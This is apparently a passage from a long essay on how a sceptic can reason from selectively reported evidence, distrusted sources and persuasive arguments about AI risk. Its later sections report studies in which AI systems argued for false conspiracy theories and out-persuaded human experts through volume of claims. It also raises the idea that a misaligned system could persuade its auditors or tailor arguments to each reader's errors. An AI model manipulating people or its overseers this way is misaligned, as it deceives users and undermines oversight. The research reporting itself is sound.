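As Milgrom himself points out, full disclosure depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can check whether the seller has reported everything. He suggests modelling a buyer who doesn't know how many facts the seller has, but doesn't pursue it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies a related case, in which the audience doesn't know whether the speaker is informed at all, and finds that unravelling fails.

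A sceptic can learn little from what a community hasn't published without good reason to think that somebody looked. In an invented example, a research group may have tested an AI system for dangerous behaviour, and would publish only an alarming result. The test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. If we know that the group ran the test, its silence has a probability of 20% if the system is dangerous and 70% if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.29. If there was only an even chance that the group ran the test, the ratio is 0.71. If the chance was one in ten, the ratio is 0.95, and the silence is almost no evidence either way.

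A source may also keep quiet because speaking would have bad consequences. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this alone isn't enough to stop unravelling. The consequences have to be so bad that some sources would rather let the audience assume the worst than speak. A small embarrassment would seldom be enough, but a researcher who knows how an AI system could help someone make a pathogen might well let people think she has no argument. So might an employee who would lose a job by describing a test result.

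A source may also be waiting to disclose good evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models an audience that can't tell how old a piece of evidence is. Under some conditions the speaker must sometimes delay good evidence, so a speaker who has disclosed nothing recently may still have some. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the audience suspects that the speaker ran further investigations after the published one and hid them, which can make even a speaker with favourable evidence less persuasive.

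The inference from silence also applies to critics. The lack of a good rebuttal to an argument about AI risk is evidence for the argument only if capable critics tried to write one and would have published it if they had succeeded.

### When a whole community shares a filter

One dishonest speaker is fairly easy to catch if others report on the same events. Davis points out that comparing reports stops working when honest people select facts in the same way because they face the same pressures. In his model, a third of facts seem to favour a community's side, a third its opponents' side, and a third are neutral. People in the community punish members who report more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones.

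Suppose there are nine relevant facts, of which three are welcome to a community, three are neutral and three are unwelcome. Each careful member reports all the welcome and neutral facts but only one unwelcome fact. Different members choose different unwelcome facts, so all nine get reported, but each unwelcome fact is repeated only a third as often as each of the others. A reader who counts mentions will think the evidence favours the community's side by three to one, but if she counts distinct facts she will find three on each side.

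Davis measures the quality of the discussion by how evenly it covers the nine facts. Full coverage scores 3.17, the careful members score 3.03, and partisans who suppress every unwelcome fact score 2.58. He warns that he made up the assumptions, so the small gap between 3.17 and 3.03 is little evidence about any real community. As a partial remedy, he proposes that people tell readers how they select what they report, so that readers can correct for the selection.

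### What two opposed advocates add

Courts try to solve the problem by hearing a second advocate with the opposite motive. In the coin example, if one advocate names every head and another names every tail, the listener learns all ten flips. But if each may name only three, and both do, she learns only that the coin landed on each side at least three times. That is equally probable with either coin, so her probability that the coin is biased towards heads stays at 50%. She learns much more if one advocate can't find three flips to name. If the advocate for tails can name only two, the other eight flips were heads, and the probability of a heads-biased coin rises to more than 98%.

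Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a reader may not need the second advocate if she reasons well about the sources' strategies, understands their interests and knows which facts are relevant, because she can then work out what each source is hiding. If she lacks that knowledge, competition between advocates isn't generally enough, although it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Our sceptic knows no machine learning, so she may not notice when both sides leave out the same test.

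Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a result from Milgrom and Roberts that the full truth comes out if, whatever it is, some source wants people to know it. That condition is plausible in a trial, where one side wants a conviction and the other an acquittal. With AI, though, the truth might be that the risk is moderate and depends mostly on one dull detail of how companies train their systems. Neither side might want to publicise that, campaigners because it is too weak and companies because it is too alarming. Yudkowsky similarly argues that two opposed camps may never properly explore a question with many sides.

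Giving both sides equal space can also mislead. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a reader who averages whatever she sees without correcting for selection. A fifth of the available studies estimate an effect at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and they fill equal space, the reader sees as many 9s as 4s and concludes that the average is 6.5.

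Cao and Sun's remedy is to give each study its own slot in advance, with half of the total space for each camp, and to leave the slot empty if its owner withholds the study. Each advocate then shows whatever would pull the reader's average, c, in the preferred direction. In a large collection, the two pulls balance when:

(1/5) × (9 − c) = (4/5) × (c − 4)

The solution is c = 5, which is the correct answer. The advocate for a high number fills only a fifth of the slots available to that side, while the opposing advocate fills four fifths of theirs. In an ordinary panel discussion on AI risk, both speakers talk for twenty minutes however much good material they have, so nobody sees the empty slots. The sceptic would learn more by asking each speaker for ten separate pieces of evidence and seeing who struggles to produce them.

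### Can anyone do the full calculation?

Everything so far has used a short list of simple reporting rules. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues that exact reasoning about a speaker's rule can be impossible even when the listener could easily predict what the speaker will say next. He shows that a listener can't satisfy all of these conditions at once:

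1. She gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
2. She is certain that the speaker says only true things.
3. Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
4. A computer program can calculate her probability for any statement.

The conflict appears if a speaker recites, one after another, every statement that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The listener gave this possibility some probability at the start. As the recitation keeps matching, her confidence that it will continue eventually passes 90%. She trusts the speaker, so she must give at least 90% to every provable statement, including those she hasn't heard, and at most 10% to every statement whose negation is provable. A program that calculated her probabilities could therefore separate all the provable statements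 from all the refutable ones. Logicians have shown that no program can do this, provided that the axioms are consistent.

The listener could predict what the speaker will say next by running the same program. The hard part is working out what the speaker's whole future list implies about arithmetic before hearing it.

This matters less to the sceptic, because she doesn't need an exact probability for every statement in arithmetic and isn't certain that her sources say only true things. She can use rough probabilities and revise them when she notices an inconsistency. A milder version of the difficulty affects her, because she can't trace every consequence of assuming that a community reports honestly but selectively. But she would make a much larger error by misjudging how widely the community searched. In nshepperd's example, the difference between six arguments and ten changed evidence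 for the claim into evidence against it. A faster computer wouldn't help her avoid that error, because she doesn't know how many arguments people tried and dropped.

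## How much weight is left in an argument from a distrusted source?

So far we have assumed that the source is selective but truthful. The sceptic may doubt its truthfulness too. Perhaps the people who warn about AI share a mistaken assumption and would keep warning whether or not the danger was real. She then can't tell how far a warning depends on the facts, and may wonder whether to count it as evidence at all.

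She can put a number on this doubt. The trust weight, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the probability that a source's reports depend on the truth in the way the source says they do. With the remaining probability, 1 − τ, the reports come from some other process, which may be careless, biased or dishonest. She doesn't know which of the two she is dealing with, so she takes a weighted average:

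probability of a report = τ × its probability from the stated source + (1 − τ) × its probability from the alternative source

She works this out for a true claim and for a false one, which gives her the likelihood ratio of the report. The economists Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that a reader who reasons this way is still following the ordinary rules of probability while being uncertain about where the message came from.

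### A single warning

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reliable source says "risk" 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An unreliable source says "risk" 90% of the time either way. The sceptic sets τ, her probability that the source is reliable, at 0.2.

If the claim is true, the probability of hearing "risk" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90. If it is false, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22, compared with 9 at face value. Her probability that the claim is true rises from 2% to 2.4%, whereas with complete trust it would have risen to 15.5%.

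The warning has lost most of its weight, but not all. Noor and Yang prove that if the alternative source carries no information about the truth, the reader's posterior lies between her prior and the face-value answer, so this kind of distrust gives her no reason to go below 2%.

The warning would be worthless only if τ were zero and the alternative source were unaffected by the truth. A bare verdict might meet both conditions, because anyone can say "risk". As dkl9 pointed out, an argument that she can follow is harder to produce, even for a biased community. Her friend's essay still has a ratio of 1.5 at τ = 0 if the earlier guess about how readily a well-resourced community would write it is right.

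An argument can also lose all its weight if the alternative to a reliable source is a systematic liar. If the sceptic thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or to say the reverse of what a reliable source would say, the two possibilities cancel and the ratio is 1. At τ = 0.2 the ratio would be 0.35, so a warning would be evidence of safety. A community that is merely mistaken about AI can't have this effect, because to be wrong so consistently it would have to know the truth and report the opposite.

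### Why an unlikely message arouses suspicion

Noor and Yang derive the weighted average by dropping one of five conditions that together force a reader to take the stated source at face value. The dropped condition, Homogeneity, requires the reader's conclusion to depend only on the ratio between the message's probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Her conclusion should therefore stay the same if the message became ten times rarer in both cases. A reader satisfies the other four conditions if and only if she updates on a mixture of the stated source and some alternative, with τ above zero. τ cannot be zero because one of the four conditions excludes readers who never change their minds.

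The paper uses the example of a text message asking for money to show why a distrustful reader breaks Homogeneity. You would worry about a close relative who sent it, but suspect a scam if it came from a slight acquaintance.

Some invented figures illustrate why. Suppose a relative asks for money 50% of the time when in need and 5% of the time otherwise, while an acquaintance asks 1% of the time when in need and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Taken at face value, either request is 10 times as likely if the person is in need. If there is a 5% chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks, that ratio falls to 5.4 for the relative and about 1.2 for the acquaintance. The acquaintance's ratio falls further because genuine requests from acquaintances are so rare that a scam becomes the better explanation.

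A startling claim about AI can lose its weight in the same way if an unreliable source would readily have made it, as with a vague prediction of disaster. A prediction that names the test a system will fail next month is also improbable, but an unreliable source would seldom risk making it. Such predictions are rare from both reliable and unreliable sources, so their rarity doesn't count against them.

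Each report also changes how much the sceptic trusts the source. With her prior of 2%, she expects a reliable source to say "risk" about 12% of the time and an unreliable one to say it 90% of the time, so hearing "risk" lowers her trust from 20% to about 3%. A believer who started with the same trust but gave the claim a 90% chance would still trust the source at about 19% after the same report. If the source then made an equally clear report on an unrelated question, the likelihood ratio would be 1.03 for the sceptic and 1.20 for the believer. Noor and Yang show that readers like these can appear to have confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already think, even though each follows Bayes' rule.

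### Twenty warnings

The sceptic has heard many warnings, and their combined weight depends on whether the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose she gives each of twenty sources a trust weight of 0.2 and treats their reliability as independent. Each warning multiplies her odds by 1.22, so twenty multiply them by about 50. Her probability rises from 2% to 51%, even though she thought each source was probably unreliable. Her trust also partly recovers, from 3% in the first source after its warning to about 11% in each source after all twenty, because the claim no longer seems so unlikely. Madsen describes this fall and rise in trust as a U-shaped path.

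Now suppose that all twenty belong to one community and would share any fault. Either the whole community is reliable, with probability 0.2, or none of it is. If the claim is false and the community is reliable, twenty false alarms in a row are practically impossible. If the community is unreliable, though, the warnings are as likely with a false claim as with a true one. For n warnings, the ratio is:

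likelihood ratio = 1 / (τ/9ⁿ + 1 − τ)

One warning gives a ratio of 1.22, and two give 1.246. As n grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − τ), which is 1.25 here. The sceptic's probability therefore can't rise above 2.5%, however many warnings she hears.

| Trust weight | One warning | Limit for any number of warnings | Highest posterior from a 2% prior |
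|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.3% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.98 | 7.8 | 50 | 51% |

Global distrust therefore limits how far testimony can move her. For testimony alone to take her from 2% to even odds, she would need to give the community a trust weight (the chance that it is sound) of about 98% before it said anything. At 80%, testimony can raise her to only 9%.

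The ceiling applies to each shared fault separately. If the twenty warnings came from four communities, five from each, and each community's errors were independent of the others', the limit would be 1.25 to the fourth power, or about 2.44. She should therefore count the separate ways the warnings could be wrong rather than the number of papers.

### When agreement makes things worse

The limit of 1/(1 − τ) depends on how an unreliable community behaves. In the example, such a community issues warnings exactly as often as a reliable one would if the danger were real. If it warned only half the time, whatever the truth, it would be very unlikely to issue twenty warnings in a row. A sceptic who saw twenty in a row would conclude that the community was reliable, and the ratio would be in the tens of thousands.

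But if an unreliable community always warns, further agreement can weaken the evidence. The ratio is about 1.20 after one or two warnings, then falls to 1.03 after twenty. A reliable community would occasionally have said something reassuring by then, so the lack of any reassurance suggests that the community is unreliable.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this effect in a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. In a biased one, perhaps because the suspect stands out, witnesses pick him 90% of the time either way. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 50%. If one line-up in a hundred is biased against the suspect for every witness, no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95% sure of his guilt. If only one in ten thousand is biased,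 confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. In their line-up model, the probability of guilt is hardly better than chance when 23 witnesses all identify the same suspect.

A fault can also be partial. Suppose an unreliable community exaggerates but still pays some attention to the facts, saying "risk" 95% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. With τ still at 0.2, twenty warnings have a combined ratio of about 34, so the ceiling no longer applies. Gunn and colleagues also find that confidence eventually rises again if the faulty test's results still depend on the truth. This calculation assumes that each warning is a separate response to the facts. If twenty authors repeat one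 weak argument, the sceptic has only one such response.

The sceptic therefore needs to decide what she suspects the sources of doing. She can still learn a lot from a large and varied body of reports if she thinks the sources exaggerate, but almost nothing if she thinks they would say the same thing whatever the facts were.

### Random errors or a shared bias?

Philosophers have studied the same problem with scientific instruments in place of communities. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models a reliable instrument as always right and an unreliable one as a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth. The unreliable instrument resembles our unreliable source, but their reliable instrument, unlike our reliable source, never makes a mistake.

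Surprisingly, in this model two reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two independent instruments. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, reports at random, with a 10% chance of a positive report each time. Two positive reports on the same claim have a likelihood ratio of 26 if they come from one such instrument, but only about 12 if they come from two. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument is reliable.

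The ranking reverses if an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 90% of the time. Two positive reports then have a ratio of 1.31 if they come from the same instrument and 1.63 if they come from different ones. This case is closer to the sceptic's worry, because she suspects a community of warning too readily.

In the model, a further positive report can even lower her confidence in the claim. Suppose a community reports two different warning signs, each of which appears 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. With the same 20% chance of reliability and 90% rate of positive reports, the first report has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, but the two reports together have a ratio of only 1.02. The signs were weak evidence to begin with, and the second report makes it more likely that the community reports signs whether or not they are present.

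Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised the assumption that a community with a fault can be modelled as a randomizer, and instead treated unreliable sources as systematically biased. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, explain that if two reports share a fault, it should push them in the same direction. Once you know that a source is biased and has answered yes, you can predict its next answer.

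With the same 20% and 90% figures, the first positive report in the biased model has a ratio of 1.28. A second report from the same source leaves the ratio at 1.28. In this comparison, independent sources always do better than sources that share their reliability. However, Claveau and Grenier find that testing several different consequences of a claim does not always help, even when the sources are probably reliable.

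The biased model fits the sceptic's fear better. A community that has adopted a mistaken assumption about how AI systems acquire goals will keep making the same mistake rather than produce warnings and reassurances at random. She may also be right to worry about random errors, such as slips in individual papers, but those can average out across papers.

### When a source speaks against its interest

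The ceiling applies only to warnings. Suppose the community with a trust weight of 0.2 now reports "no risk". If the claim is false, the probability of this report is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the claim is true, it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10. The ratio is 2.6 in favour of the claim being false, which lowers the sceptic's probability from 2% to about 0.8%. This one reassurance moves her further than any number of the community's warnings could.

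A reassurance is a statement against interest, and it carries weight because a biased source would seldom make one. The first reassurance raises the sceptic's trust in the community from 20% to 69%, and a second brings the combined ratio to 17. A warning that follows a reassurance has a ratio of 2.6, compared with 1.22 on its own, because she now has a reason to think that the community responds to evidence.

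A report against a source's interest keeps its full face value if an unreliable source would never make such a report. In one of Noor and Yang's examples, a dishonest sender wants the reader to believe in a certain state of the world, so it always sends the signal that supports that state. The other signal can only have come from an honest sender, so the reader can take it at face value. In our example, the ratio for such a report would be 9, however little the reader trusted the source beforehand.

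Real communities are less consistent. Their members may publish an occasional reassuring result to look balanced, as in Davis's model, where the community tolerates a few unwelcome facts. If an unreliable community said "no risk" 30% of the time, the ratio for a reassurance would fall from 2.6 to about 1.6. The sceptic also has to know which conclusion serves a source's interests, and this is unclear when a company calls its own system dangerous.

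### What the sceptic can check for herself

The sceptic needs to weight a claim by her trust in its source only when she has to take the source's word for it. If she can check a result herself, she doesn't need to ask whether the author would have reported it truthfully.

Mathematicians depend on this distinction. Easwaran (2009) argues in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that an acceptable proof is transferable. Fallis explains in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that a mathematician given such a proof by another can verify the theorem without relying on the other's testimony.

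According to Easwaran, some numerical arguments lack this property even though a reader can check every line. To find out whether a large number is prime, a computer can test it with randomly chosen smaller numbers. In a standard version of the test, a number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes ten random tests is below one in a million. A reader can repeat all ten calculations, but *Transferable and fixable proofs* (2023) notes that she can't check whether the author chose the smaller numbers at random. An author with a number that isn't prime might need only about forty tries to collect ten passes. *Deductive proofs* (2012) also points out that the reader must trust the author not to have picked the favourable cases.

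Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disagrees, arguing that these arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. In practice, a reader with a computer can settle the matter by choosing ten new numbers herself, but she can't learn from the author's page alone how the author chose the original ten.

Published findings about AI systems raise the same difficulty. Suppose a research group releases a test that gives an alarming result 90% of the time if a system is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. The sceptic reruns the test on the same system and gets the same result. She now knows that the group didn't make it up, which removes the trust weight but not the selection factor. If the group tried five such tests, whose errors are independent, and released one that came out alarming, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4 rather than 9, because a dangerous system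 would almost certainly produce at least one alarm and a safe one would do so 41% of the time. If the group tried twenty, the ratio is about 1.1.

She can avoid both by designing a new test that she would count whatever the result. Its ratio is 9. Three independent tests of this kind would have a combined ratio of 729, and her doubts about the community would not limit that figure, provided that she can trust her own checking. These ratios apply to the claim that the system is dangerous in the way the test measures. She would still need an argument that this danger would lead to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

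### Does a good argument make its author irrelevant?

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* suggests that the sceptic should forget about the community once she has understood its argument. In its first example, a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. The listener, Arthur, believes only the geologist, and he is right to consider who is speaking because he has little else to go on. In the next example, two other speakers make surprising claims about physics. One gives a detailed explanation with references and the other gives an unconvincing argument with several leaps of faith, so Arthur can judge the explanations themselves.

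An argument "screens off" authority if, once you know the argument, learning who made it shouldn't change your probability any further. This is right about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because a valid deduction stays valid even when a dishonest person writes it down. The sceptic can therefore check Carlsmith's multiplication, or whether instrumental convergence follows from its assumptions, without setting any value for τ.

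Screening off can fail in other parts of an argument, because authors may know things that they didn't or couldn't write down. An engineer who has trained AI systems for ten years may have a sense of how they fail that no essay conveys. The engineer's confidence is then additional evidence, even after the sceptic has read the essay. How much that evidence counts depends on the trust weight, as with any other testimony.

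The author's identity can also show how hard someone searched for the argument. The effort of that search determined whether nshepperd's four arguments counted for or against the claim, so a sceptic who understands all four perfectly may still need to know who collected them.

Most arguments about AI also contain premises that a reader without technical training has to accept from someone else. The essay her friend sent may give a valid argument from five premises, one of which is that training often gives AI systems goals their developers didn't intend. She can check the logic herself, but she can't judge the experiments behind that premise. Suppose she has only the word of a community she trusts at 0.2, and she thinks that an untrustworthy community would assert the premise whatever the experiments showed. Then even twenty assurances from that community would raise her odds on the premise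 by a factor of at most 1.25.

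## Can the sceptic trust their own reaction to an argument?

A sceptic who can follow an argument herself relies on her own judgement instead of trusting the author. She read her friend's essay carefully and found no mistake. This is evidence that the argument is sound only if she would probably have noticed a mistake.

The blogger Scott Alexander decided not to trust his own reaction to arguments on some subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory. The book seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so easily fooled. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and this went on for several more rounds.

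Alexander changed his mind after reading other cranks. They variously explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. He found each theory practically proven, but they contradict one another, so at most one of the four can be right. He therefore knew that at least three false arguments had convinced him, but not which ones. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and accepted what professors of archaeology believe.

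Alexander reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way, so he should stick with his prior. He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He is also glad that some people never adopt the policy, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

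### When is convincingness evidence?

Alexander's reasoning holds only if the two kinds of argument are equally convincing to the person hearing them. The table shows what happens when they aren't, using invented figures for three readers who each start at 2%.

| Reader | Convinced if the claim is true | Convinced if it is false | Ratio if convinced | Ratio if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
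| Has some skill | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Can check most steps | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 |

The novice should stay at 2% whatever she reads. The reader who can check most steps should go to about 8% if the case convinces her and to about 0.3% if it doesn't. A reader is unlikely to be convinced by true and false cases at exactly the same rate, but nearly equal rates are almost as uninformative. If she is convinced by 90% of true cases and 85% of false ones, the ratio is 1.06, so being convinced should move her only from 2% to 2.1%.

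If the novice's reactions to arguments don't depend on the truth, finding an argument weak gives her no more evidence against a claim than finding one persuasive gives her for it. Someone who ignores every persuasive essay on AI risk for Alexander's reasons, but counts each bad one as evidence against the risk, is using two different rules.

Sticking with a prior also doesn't mean ruling the claim out. Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever amateur is right about the Bronze Age, but his reasoning only supports keeping his prior. In archaeology that prior may be close to zero, because the professors agree. The sceptic has no such agreement to rely on, and deferring to the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys would leave her taking the risk seriously.

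She also belongs in more than one row of the table. She can check Carlsmith's arithmetic, has some skill at judging whether companies would deploy a risky system, and is a novice on how training shapes an AI system's goals. So her failure to find a fault is good evidence that the arithmetic is correct, but almost no evidence that the claims about training are.

### What happens when an AI system makes the case

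Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Alexander's premise in the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI system instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the system arguing in favour was nearly always arguing for something untrue.

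The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and participants couldn't check claims in the middle of a conversation. When the model argued for the theory, people's belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against the theory, their belief fell by 12.1 points. On average, the false side moved people about as far as the true side, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

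Very large changes of mind were more informative. Of those who heard the AI system argue against their theory, which was usually the true side, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard it argue for their theory. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in their fourth experiment.

The speaker's instructions also mattered. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by about 11 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. The second effect was smaller partly because, in some conversations, the system began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it kept arguing for the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements taken out of context, much as Yudkowsky's salesman did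 with the blue stamp.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released as a preprint in June 2026 and since revised) compared AI systems with skilled human advocates in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

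| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI system and studied what it would have written in their place, but their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7p.

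Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI systems' advantage to volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, this number closely predicted persuasive effect (an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Counting only the accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

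The policy proposals had no agreed right answer, so this study can't show whether true claims have an advantage. It does suggest that how strong a case seems to a reader depends heavily on how many claims it contains. If an AI system helped write her friend's essay, the sceptic should expect to find it convincing even if its conclusion is false. Suppose that an ordinary essay would convince her 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, and that an AI system raises these figures to 95% and 90%. The ratio between the two figures falls from 1.5 to 1.06, so being convinced becomes much weaker evidence that the claim is true. The same applies to a reassuring essay.

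When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Waiting would therefore protect the sceptic from some of the persuasion, but people also forget good arguments.

The result also bears on the fourth step of the case for AI risk, that people fail to stop dangerous systems in time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers didn't intend could use persuasion on its auditors. The same experiments are therefore a reason for the sceptic to give less weight to well-written essays and to think the risk slightly higher.

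### Why the best argument looks better than it is

Somebody has usually chosen an argument over others before it reaches the sceptic. In a 2006 paper, the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler described a bias in such choices, which they called the "optimizer's curse". If you estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will probably be too high, because an error in an option's favour makes it more likely to come first.

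Suppose a community produces twenty worthless arguments and judges the strength of each with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The arguments will look worthless on average, but the best-looking one will, on average, seem 1.87 standard deviations stronger than it is. With a hundred arguments, the figure is 2.51. Unlike the reader in nshepperd's calculation, nobody here knows how good even the visible argument is.

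The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their original paper with figures for a choice among three options. When the options are equally good, the chosen one disappoints by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is only 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, so the curse weakens more slowly than that paper suggested.

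The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a choice may be good even if the estimate that led to it is too high. A community may have correctly identified its best argument for AI risk and still overrate it. To correct for this, a reader should shrink her estimate towards the strength she would expect of a typical argument. If her errors in judging arguments are about as large as the true differences between them, she should halve the argument's apparent distance from the average. An argument that looks two standard deviations better than average is then probably only one standard deviation better.

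Even though the sceptic didn't choose the essay, the curse affects her to the extent that she makes the same mistakes as the people who did. If her errors are unrelated to the community's, the argument that looks best to the community among the twenty worthless ones will on average look worthless to her. It will look about 0.9 standard deviations strong to her if the correlation between her errors and theirs is one half, and 1.87 if their errors are identical. Readers who share the community's assumptions and way of writing are therefore the worst placed to judge what it sends them, and a second opinion is most useful from someone who tends to make different mistakes.

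An AI system could make the problem worse. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that such a system can draft many replies and choose the most persuasive one, as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. It could do this separately for each reader by predicting the errors that reader would make.

The sceptic also selects for arguments that seem strong when she looks for reasons to disbelieve. If she reads twenty objections to the case for AI risk and remembers the most impressive one, she will probably overrate it, because she selected it for how strong it seemed.

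### Should she set her own reasoning aside?

The discovery that one is easily fooled is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged one's evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to it.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes someone who is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and who concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He is certain until the experimenters tell him that they have put a drug in his coffee. The drug ruins the logical reasoning of 80% of people, who almost always get such simple puzzles wrong while feeling normal. Christensen argues that he should now be much less confident, even if he is one of the 20% the drug doesn't affect and his reasoning was perfect.

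The puzzle's premises still prove the answer, but the solver can't use that proof to show that the drug didn't affect him. If he could, he could also reason that his answer is correct, that drugged people get wrong answers, and that he must therefore be immune. Many drugged people would say the same. Christensen concludes that the solver has to set aside his original reasons, at least to some extent, when he judges how reliable he is. Without them, he knows only that four out of five people in his position are wrong.

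Christensen describes a similar rule for disagreements, from Adam Elga. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should ask how likely she was, before either saw the bill, to be right in a disagreement like this. The answer is about 50%, and the friend who got $43 can't raise it by pointing to her own result.

Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that two equally reliable people don't always have to give each other's opinions equal weight. He accepts that they should in some cases, such as when two equally good thermometers give different readings. But on his "total evidence view", the original evidence still counts after a disagreement, along with the fact that someone disagrees. If one juror read the evidence correctly and another misread it, the first may have good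 reason to revise their opinion less than the second.

If the original evidence stopped counting, two people who had both misread it could make their opinions reasonable just by meeting halfway. Kelly's view avoids this odd result, but it is weak as advice because the juror who misread the evidence will also think she read it correctly.

The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of reasoner. Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* uses the example of 23 × 17 = 391. A perfect reasoner who knew she was perfect would have no reason to doubt the answer, whatever anyone told her about her arithmetic. Real people make mistakes, so they should usually become less confident when they get evidence of one. The philosopher Declan Smithies largely agrees in a comment on the post. Schwarz adds that it is hard to say how much less confident they should be, because nobody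 has a good model of how imperfect reasoners should reason.

On this view, the sceptic should follow Christensen when judging the technical parts of the essay. She knows she is a novice there, and finding those parts compelling doesn't show that she is a good judge of them. She can give more weight to her own reasoning about the statistics, because her past results give her an independent reason to trust it. *Respecting All The Evidence* also argues against ignoring either kind of evidence, and proposes a principle for combining them.

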